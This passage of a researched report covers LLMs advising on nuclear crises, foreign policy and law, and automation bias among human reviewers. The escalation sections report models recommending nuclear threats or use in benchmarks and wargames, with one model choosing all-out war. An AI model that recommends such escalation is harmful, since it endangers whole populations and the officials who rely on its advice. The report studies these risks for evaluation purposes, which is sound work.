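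In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its answers and Zhipu's GLM did so in 23%, with the other models in between. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. The rate of recommending the use of nuclear weapons was below 2% for every model and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

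GPT-5.2 appears in both this benchmark and Payne's games, where it reached the level Payne classes as nuclear use in 9 of its 14 appearances. The results differ partly because each game involves many decisions, and nuclear use in any one of them counts. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games with 31 decisions would include it. A government that consults a model repeatedly during a crisis faces this cumulative risk, even if each answer is very unlikely to recommend an attack. Payne's games also rewarded aggression, which the benchmark's questions did not.

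The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression was therefore noise. But noise matters more in a crisis than across many insurance claims, because a government may ask once and act on the answer, and the rival's reply then makes the consequences hard to undo. Consistency also doesn't guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

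Restraint in one area didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. All eight opposed acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of their answers. An evaluation limited to crises would miss these differences between areas.

The benchmark had no human participants, so it compares the models with one another. Jensen and colleagues explain that a useful human baseline would need many experts, because experts can disagree sharply. They propose collecting expert answers to the same scenarios as a next step.

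### Scenario, country and wording

A deadline seems to have had a large effect on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. Without one, the model lost all four of its games against the other two models, and the median of its most severe actions was moving nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median rose to between threatening to destroy cities and issuing a final warning. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times an accident had made its chosen action more severe. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

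Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also involved more extreme threats, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. To isolate the effect of the deadline, someone would have to run the same crisis with and without it. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one kind of crisis may not be restrained in another.

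A model's advice also depends on which country it is advising. In otherwise identical scenarios from the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found almost the reverse. It tested seven older models on 400 broader foreign policy questions, and they were most aggressive when representing the United States or the United Kingdom. The models may associate different countries with different kinds of force, or the results may differ because the models in the later benchmark are newer.

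A model can be right to answer differently about different countries. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Models mentioned China's policy in 25% of the answers about China that the researchers examined in detail. An adviser that ignored these policies would give poor advice. But a model might also attribute an aggressive policy to a rival that does not have one, and officials would then respond to the model's prediction rather than to the rival's conduct.

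Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding sentences to some prompts that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. DeepSeek was affected most, choosing nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often when the strike mentioned was strategic. The same sentences raised the rate by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Two-thirds of the escalation prompts included such sentences, so the overall rates are probably slightly higher than neutral questions would have produced. Jensen and colleagues also cite research by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

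### Instructions that reduce escalation

If wording can increase escalation, it can also reduce it. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either its instructions or the temperature (randomness) of its answers. They ran each version ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
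| None | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Each instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about the subject, which suggests that the model already had relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature.

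The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because it tested only one small model, which the researchers chose because they expected it to be hard to control. Even with the best instruction, escalation increased over the 14 days, though its final level was 42% lower than without the instruction. Nuclear actions fell to zero, but there had been only about six across the ten unmodified games. A 50-word instruction more than halved the escalation score, so someone who wants a tougher adviser might be able to raise it with an equally short one.

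A lower score is also not always better. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, and restraint can invite aggression. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and other models came to exploit this. An instruction to de-escalate would reduce *a* in the simple model of two advisers, but a rival that noticed might respond by raising *b*.

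### What governments use

Armed forces use AI and national security agencies have begun to use LLMs, but there is little public information about any use for crisis advice. Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that US national security users had started working with versions of commercial models such as ChatGPT, and that developers were building applications to help senior officials plan for different scenarios and compare courses of action. They describe a possible future use in which a staff officer gives an LLM data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

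Armed forces' use of AI for battlefield decisions is better documented. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defence contractors have built programs that assign tasks to drones and propose steps for finding and attacking targets. Several contractors have partnered with leading AI companies. The US Department of Defense's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy is to combine information from all its forces and use AI to analyse it for commanders. One of the strategy's aims is to include nuclear command and communications. These plans don't show that an LLM advises anyone on nuclear weapons, since many of the systems involved may not be LLMs.

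Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These commitments don't cover the summaries, forecasts and lists of options given to the person who decides.

Evidence about foreign ministries is thinner. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes many of the first uses of AI in foreign policy as apparently administrative, with growing interest in analysis, planning and advice. Governments have reasons to conceal which systems they use and for what, and suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about failures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many ministries or allied governments rely on the same model. No public evidence shows that a government has escalated a real crisis because of an LLM's advice.

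### What existing tests leave out

Pozniak and Sania argued in July 2026 that researchers have barely begun to evaluate AI for foreign policy. The field includes negotiations, sanctions and diplomatic positions as well as the use of force, and they identify three reasons why it is hard to test:

- A test has to limit the available actions, but diplomats can combine proposals, legal instruments and tactics in an enormous number of ways, and can even negotiate changes to the rules.
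- The right answer is often unknown. Governments hide their preferences and bluff, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a state had acted differently.
- Governments pursue several aims at once, such as security, trade, legitimacy and support at home. Deciding how much each should count is a political choice, so no single score can measure success.

Jensen and colleagues' results illustrate the first of these problems. When they repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating under certain conditions, but the original questions had only let them cooperate or refuse. Diplomats often make conditional offers, so a test without them may make a model look uncooperative when it would have negotiated. In the escalation scenarios, models chose the extra option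 in only 12 of 64 answers, so those results are probably less distorted.

To find out how much research exists, Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 publications from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 relevant papers. They used keywords to select 1,370 candidates and an LLM to help assess them. They also examined 500 of the rejected publications and found no clear omissions. If those 500 were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with up to about 470 missed papers among the rest. The search also couldn't find classified evaluations. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but public research is probably scarce.

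Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking foreign-policy work into limited tasks that researchers can test separately, and having people combine the results and make the final judgement. For example, an evaluator could check whether a summary of a foreign minister's speech preserves the conditions attached to a threat, a question with a much clearer answer than whether a government should impose sanctions.

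Tests of small tasks would miss some dangerous tendencies. A summary that makes each foreign statement sound slightly more hostile might pass an accuracy test, because its facts would be correct. Evaluators could detect such a slant by asking specialists to rate the hostility of both the original statements and the summaries, then averaging the differences over many cases. They would also need to test whole exchanges, with people or different models on the other side, because the effect of a slant depends on how the other side replies.

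## Laws drafted and interpreted with language models

A badly chosen word in a statute affects every case the statute later governs. Suppose 100,000 people a year apply for a benefit, and a drafting mistake excludes 2,000 of them. Even careful officials must refuse those 2,000 each year until the legislature amends the clause or a court reads it differently.

Random variation between an LLM's answers tends to average out when the model decides claims, but not when it drafts a law, because the legislature enacts only one draft. If the model writes "and" in half of its drafts and "or" in the other half, the statute will contain only one of them. Every later decision will follow that wording, so a random choice acts like a bias once it becomes law.

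Bills have a protection that most insurance claims lack, because drafting lawyers, committees and political opponents may all read a bill and notice a mistake before it takes effect.

### Drafting, summarising and checking

Governments use LLMs to draft, summarise and check legal text. An error in drafting can become law. An error in a summary does not change the text but may mislead the people who vote on it. If an LLM misses an error when checking, the text is no worse than before, as long as people still check it as carefully as they would without it.

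McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that in 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a symbolic resolution, written by ChatGPT, expressing support for Congress's attention to AI. The US Department of Transportation's reported plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini matters more, because companies and travellers have to obey regulations. The Department of Education is also experimenting with AI in drafting. McQue reports that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human author.

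Congress has no such requirement either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a House member's aide left Claude's name on a piece of legislative work. This was embarrassing, but House rules allow AI to edit or even write such material.

Some of these drafts reach the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Politico report based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups were sending in drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent longer fixing these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves.

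That is one anonymous person's impression, not a timed comparison. The office was also under pressure for other reasons. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. Since the 116th Congress, the number of lawyers in the office has grown by 59%, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them now have less than ten years' service. LLMs could add to the workload even if their drafts were as good as those of congressional staff, because they make it much easier to produce and submit a draft.

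The best figures on how well LLMs summarise bills come from the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis. Over two years it tested six LLMs on 3,000 bill summaries, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, Legis1 reports. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service needed another $1.6 million a year for better models and specialist staff, according to FedScoop (2026). She also said she was not confident in the accuracy of AI analysis, according to the House Administration Committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

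The 3% figure counts only summaries that met all four standards, so the other 97% did not necessarily contain factual errors. A summary with an independent 40% chance of meeting each standard would meet all four only 2.6% of the time. Some of the models were probably also out of date by the end of the two years. Comparing the models with people would require knowing how many of the analysts' own first drafts met the same standards.

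Britain's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes for officials, though some of those responses may now be machine-written. An error could affect a law before anyone has drafted it. If the tool merges an unusual objection with a common one, the officials who write the policy may never see the unusual one.

Checking has produced a clear success in Estonia, where an AI tool found a mistake people had made in a law on gambling tax. People who know what a clause is meant to do can easily overlook what it actually does. A program that misses different mistakes is therefore useful even if it misses more of them. If lawyers miss 10% of drafting errors and a program misses 30%, both will miss only 3%, provided their failures are independent.

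Other checks require a judgement about policy. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to find regulations they could streamline, aiming to cut regulation by a third. Everyone would agree that a missing tax rate is a mistake, but whether a safety rule is unnecessary depends on how much risk the public should bear.

### Ambiguity collapse

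Laws often contain words such as "reasonable" or "harmful" that have several defensible readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) introduced the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model replaces these readings with a single one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. The term also covers vague words such as "tall", which have one meaning but no clear boundary. It excludes words that have only one correct sense in context.

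One example is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a new law. In 2023, the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review every book. The law didn't specify how explicit a passage had to be, but the district needed a yes or no for each title.

Courts and officials also have to choose between readings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when an LLM does it. The same tendency affects answers to an enormous number of questions, users are more likely to treat the answer as final, and there is usually no named author or appeal procedure. The researchers accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. In legislation, however, drafters may leave the wording open deliberately. Two parties that disagree about what "affordable" housing is may both vote for a bill that leaves the word undefined,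 and the bill could lose its majority if a model adds a definition.

### Two readings of a silent rule

The best evidence of ambiguity collapse comes from exam marking in Thailand. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 LLMs marked the same 15 essay answers to mock bar-exam questions. The examiners and LLMs all had the question, a model answer and the official marking regulation.

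The regulation ranks each answer by whether its conclusion is correct and by how good its reasoning is. These criteria were enough for the examiners and models to give similar marks on ten of the 15 answers. The other five answered a question about whether a company is bound by a director who exceeds his authority. The candidates whose marks were contested reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, leaving out the section that protects outsiders who acted in good faith. The regulation doesn't specify whether reasoning with such an omission is "unusable" or still "good".

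| | Mark out of 10 on the contested answers |
|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1–2 |
| Examiners B and C | 6–8 |
| 22 models | 5–8 on average |
| 3 models | between 3 and 5 on average |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.33 on average |

No model consistently applied examiner A's reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, but some of its marks fell outside A's range. The three models in the middle gave marks that fit neither reading. Eight of the 26 models had also sat the exam, and their exam results did not predict which reading they applied as markers.

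The usual statistics would make the models look better than the examiners, who disagreed mostly about the point on which the regulation is silent. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several judges and, like kappa, is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance. Over all 15 answers, it was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers that the regulation covered and −0.34 on the other five. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that the common practice of choosing the LLM that agrees best with a panel of experts will automatically favour the majority reading.

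The rarer A's reading is among examiners, the less surprising the result. If a third of examiners shared it and each model answered like an examiner picked independently at random, the chance that none of the 26 models would adopt it would be (2/3)²⁶, or about 1 in 38,000. If only one examiner in 20 shared it, the chance would be 26%. Three examiners are too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth, and the models were classified from three answers to one question. The study therefore shows that ambiguity collapse can happen across many suppliers' models at once, but not how often it does.

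The collapse would have helped these candidates, because nearly all the models took the more generous view. A candidate needs about half marks to pass, so a difference of four to seven points on one question could decide the result. But the Bar Council could miss a gap in its regulation that it would otherwise notice and could fill when its examiners disagreed, because 22 similar marks would suggest that there was no gap.

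### Finding the cases on which models disagree

Language models do not always interpret the same law in the same way. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine LLMs to turn ten provisions of European Union law, on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and AI, into formal logic. Each model produced a tree of conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or", that determine a yes-or-no conclusion at the top, such as whether a practice is prohibited.

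A simplified example shows how to compare two trees. Let *a* mean that a system sorts people by their physical features, *b* that it infers their race, and *c* that the police are using it. One model reads the provision as a ban with an exception for the police, and another as a ban without exceptions:

$$f_1 = a \land b \land \lnot c \qquad\qquad f_2 = a \land b$$

The two formulas give different answers exactly when *a*, *b* and *c* are all true. A lawyer could find this by checking all eight combinations of the three facts, but 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. Vernie and Grabmair therefore used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. For each pair of trees, it found the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a disagreement. Another LLM then turned some of these sets into short stories that a lawyer could assess.

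Two trees with similar structures often gave different results in many cases, so a reviewer could not have found the disagreements by comparing the structures. The models split about evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this point.

Some of the other disagreements may be artefacts of how the trees were compared. The trees used different wording, so Vernie and Grabmair needed an LLM to decide which conditions in two trees meant the same thing. They could check that its decisions were consistent, but not that they were correct. They also had no trees written by lawyers, so they could compare the models only with one another and not with human interpretation.

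Even so, a drafting office could use the method on a bill before the vote, while legislators can still decide what they mean. It would find only ambiguities on which the models disagree. If every model read a clause the same way, as 22 of them did with the Thai regulation, the solver would report no disagreement, and the office would still need lawyers, who might read the clause differently.

### Language models compared with judges

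The effect of a law also depends on who applies it. A formalist judge decides by the letter of a rule and gives little weight to sympathy, purpose or consequences. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o took the place of the judge in an experiment that researchers had earlier run with 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

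Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. The human results are fairly uncertain because about eight judges decided each version of the case. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

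GPT-5 showed the same tendency in a second experiment. In the hypothetical case, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes how Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the answer in advance, for instance by requiring the law of the place where the accident happened. Under a standard, the judge weighs considerations such as which state has the closest connection with the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges.

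One interpretation is that the machine is more faithful to the law. People plan their affairs around published rules, and the outcome of a case should not depend on whether the judge likes the litigant. Posner gave this view some support in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that the judges in the second experiment had reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

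The other interpretation is that judges depart from rules for good reasons. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's argument that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad result. In his lecture, Posner noted that law students are as formalistic as AI and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also suggested that LLMs are formalistic because they learn from published opinions, which justify decisions in formal terms and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

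The 52% figure doesn't show which view is right. A judge who tossed a coin between two states' laws would apply the correct one about 50% of the time. So would a judge who always chose the law that compensated the injured passenger, if the correct law did so in half of the versions. The first judge would err at random, while the second would follow a consistent principle and be marked wrong whenever it conflicted with the law. Telling them apart would require checking whether departures from the law were concentrated in cases where following it seemed unjust, and whether different judges departed in the same cases. Both views may be partly right, and the inconsistent outcomes suggest that at least some of the 48% was plain error.

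When a legal standard requires a judge to weigh several considerations, a departure from the expected answer may be a legitimate use of the discretion that the law grants. A score of 100% is therefore less clearly an achievement on a standard than on a rule.

Formalism would also change what legislators need to write. They can keep a statute short if they expect judges to soften it in hard cases. If an LLM applied the same text and was as reluctant to make exceptions as such models have been elsewhere, the outcomes would be harsher. The legislature would then have to list the exceptions in advance, and it would probably miss some.

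Formalist models can still decide differently, because the law often permits more than one course. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer arrived and the other party could be fully compensated. Some legal scholars consider such a breach efficient, while others object that it breaks a promise. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A business that switched from one model to the other would get nearly the opposite advice under the same law.

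### What would ordinary people understand?

American judges often interpret a disputed word by asking what ordinary speakers of English would take it to mean. In one case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked LLMs whether this counted as landscaping, and argued that they could help with such questions because they are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing. Their answers did not determine the outcome of the case.

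Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that argument with 138 invented disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers accessories in a car, and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation device. An earlier study had asked 1,338 native English speakers in the United States whether the policyholder was covered. Purushothama and colleagues gave the disputes to 15 models, with each question worded in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the person was covered, others asked whether the person was *not* covered, and some reversed the order of the options.

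These changes could reverse a model's conclusion, so a lawyer could try several phrasings and show the court the one that favoured the client. Only some models' answers correlated with people's, and only for some wordings. Even then, the correlation was moderate at best. Fourteen of the 15 models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and the other was GPT-4, so newer systems may do better. They would still need testing, because the case for using them rests on their agreement with ordinary people.

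A single answer from a model would also not be enough evidence of a word's ordinary meaning. US Chief Justice John Roberts has suggested that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. If 55 thought a trampoline was landscaping and 45 did not, the court would learn that "landscaping" was ambiguous. Many legal systems then apply another principle, such as reading an unclear insurance policy in the customer's favour. If a model only answered "yes", the court would not see the ambiguity that is the reason for applying that principle.

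### Terms that the parties left out

Models did much better at working out what the parties to a contract had agreed. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, August 2026) reports an experiment using real contracts with one negotiated term removed, usually one that set out what would happen if a certain event occurred. Readers received the rest of the contract and a scenario in which the missing term would matter, and had to predict what that term provided.

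Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59%, and the LLMs reached 88%. The method has an advantage over most tests of legal interpretation because the parties themselves had written the right answer. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts, and when Arbel and Hoffman changed terms in the original contracts, the models' predictions changed in the direction the new bargain implied.

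This is consistent with the poor results on ordinary meaning, because predicting what commercial lawyers wrote is a different task from predicting how lay people understand a word, and LLMs are trained on a great many contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general information about how such deals work and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

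The models' errors follow from this. They were almost always right about terms that were normal for the market but only about 60% right about unusual ones, which was still more accurate than every human group. Suppose a small supplier accepted a lower price in return for an unusual right to cancel, but the contract doesn't record that right clearly. A court that relied on a model might replace the right with the usual term, and the supplier would lose something it had paid for. A second model might well produce the same replacement, because different models tended to return the same answer.

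Real gaps may also be harder to fill than these artificial ones. The parties had agreed on every term that Arbel and Hoffman removed, whereas a real gap may exist because nobody thought of the problem or the parties could not agree. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts should treat predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest, and that parties who want a model used should name it in the contract. They suggest that the method might extend to statutes, but statutes are harder because hundreds of legislators may have voted for the same words with different intentions.

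### One word from draft to enforcement

In a hypothetical case, a legislature wants to pay people who care for a sick relative "in the same household". Some members think the phrase includes a daughter who lives in the flat next door and shares meals and bills with her mother. Others think it requires a shared address. A staff member asks an LLM for a draft, which defines a household as "persons living at the same address". A drafting lawyer deletes the definition because the members have not agreed on it, and the bill passes without defining the word.

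The welfare agency then uses an LLM to summarise the new law for its staff. According to the summary, the carer must live at the same address as the relative. Officials approve the summary because it is accurate for most of the families they have in mind. A contractor builds the payment system from the summary, and the system refuses the claim if the two address fields differ.

Suppose 100,000 carers apply and 8,000 of them live next door. If officials had decided the claims and 60% had read "household" broadly, about 4,800 of the 8,000 would have been paid. Some of the other 3,200 would have heard of others in the same position who were paid and appealed, which would have brought the question before a court. The system refuses all 8,000, so nobody has a conflicting decision to point to. If 0.2% of them appealed, the rate that the lawsuits over nH Predict allege for insurance denials, a tribunal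 would hear from 16 people.

The summary could just as easily have used the broad reading, and the system would then have paid all 8,000. That is arguably fairer than a payment that depends on which official opens the file. Either way, a sentence in a staff summary settles a question that the legislature deliberately left open. An auditor who compared the system's decisions with the summary would find that they matched perfectly, and would have to check the statute to discover that the summary differed from it.

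## Why human review misses systematic errors

Insurers, hospitals and legislatures count on people to correct a machine's mistakes before they do harm. The usefulness of this review depends mainly on the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. If a program errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors leaves 1% of cases wrong, and one who catches 20% leaves 4%.

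Reviewers can also add errors by changing decisions that were right. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, the error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

With *e* at 5%, *c* at 20% and *f* at 1%, this comes to 4.95%, so the review achieves almost nothing.

A single catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose a program makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 claims. Of these, 4,000 are scattered slips, and 1,000 come from one systematic misjudgement of an unusual illness. A reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the systematic errors:

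| | Before review | After one review | After a second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Systematic errors | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Systematic share of all errors | 20% | 69% | 95% |

The first review catches 74% of errors overall, but it gives almost no protection to patients with the unusual illness. The results in the second column are also optimistic, because they hold only if the second reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

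Human reviewers probably catch few systematic errors. These errors often come from a rule that works in most cases, so the result looks plausible, whereas a misplaced decimal point stands out. A reviewer who sees the same decision every week may come to see it as normal practice. An LLM can also supply a fluent reason for it every time.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on doctors and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

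When the program's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists caught the error and gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time, so they also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The program made errors far more often than it would in a hospital, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the share of errors radiologists catch in routine screening could be quite different.

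Reviewers have even less information to work with when the program leaves something out. In another experiment Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. LLMs that check other LLMs' work have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that an LLM told to look for omissions flagged 25.6% of clinical notes with a missing fact, but also 12.1% of complete notes. In the paper's best method, the LLM listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete ones.

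Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't establish whether they would have done worse.

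*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

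The traffic light came from the average rating of three LLMs from different families, so this result probably overstates how much the light would help with systematic errors. There is no particular reason to expect other models to share an error that a researcher planted. If all the models had the same blind spot, the light would probably be green.

### Fluent reasons

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, examined whether an LLM's wording can lead people away from a correct decision. They recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience, and collected 939 answers to sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each participant chose an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer.

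On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of all cases. Changes from wrong to right were about six times as common, ranging from 10.1% to 25.6% depending on the model. With the analyses, overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

The 2.81% is a share of all answers, including those that were wrong to begin with. Of the answers that were right at first, participants abandoned 10.3% when the model was wrong and 5.6% even when it was right. In one case, a patient with earwax reported hearing well, and a participant gave up the correct answer after the model's output mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

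Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes to the models' language, and 58.9% of the explanations they classified showed deference to the AI as an expert source. But the experiment didn't present the same facts in different words to separate groups of people, so it can't separate the effect of wording from that of content. In a further test, the researchers varied only the wording and decisions changed, but LLMs stood in for the human decision-makers.

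Participants kept about 90% of their right answers when the model was wrong, far better than the radiologists' catch rates. Committing to an answer first may have helped by giving them their own judgement to compare with the machine's. But the tasks were very different, and nobody in Cheng and colleagues' experiment read the analysis before answering.

Explanations of a program's decisions do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with AI.

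### The same deference can improve decisions

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), deferring to the machine was mostly beneficial. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either a white man or a Black woman, who followed the same script.

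Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. These gains did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.88), but with 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The advice also didn't close the initial gap between the two patients. Every physician received the advice, so the gains only compare accuracy before and after it, and some of the improvement could have come from having a second chance to think.

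Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer to the triage question, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Much of the improvement came from this question. When Goh and colleagues put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes made the same error as 62% of the physicians and recommended a stress test within two or three days. Physicians who already favored the stress test would have had little reason to question that advice.

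People can also reject good advice. In a separate randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on complex diagnoses. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little. A physician who distrusted all of the model's advice would catch its errors but lose its benefits, so catching many errors is valuable only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

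### A bias that outlasts the machine

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) studied a systematic error. Participants examined images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictitious disease according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI recommended the correct answer for every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. People could classify these samples fairly easily by themselves.

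In two of the experiments, with about 200 participants each, the AI was available in only one phase for some or all of them. Their error rates on the critical samples were:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

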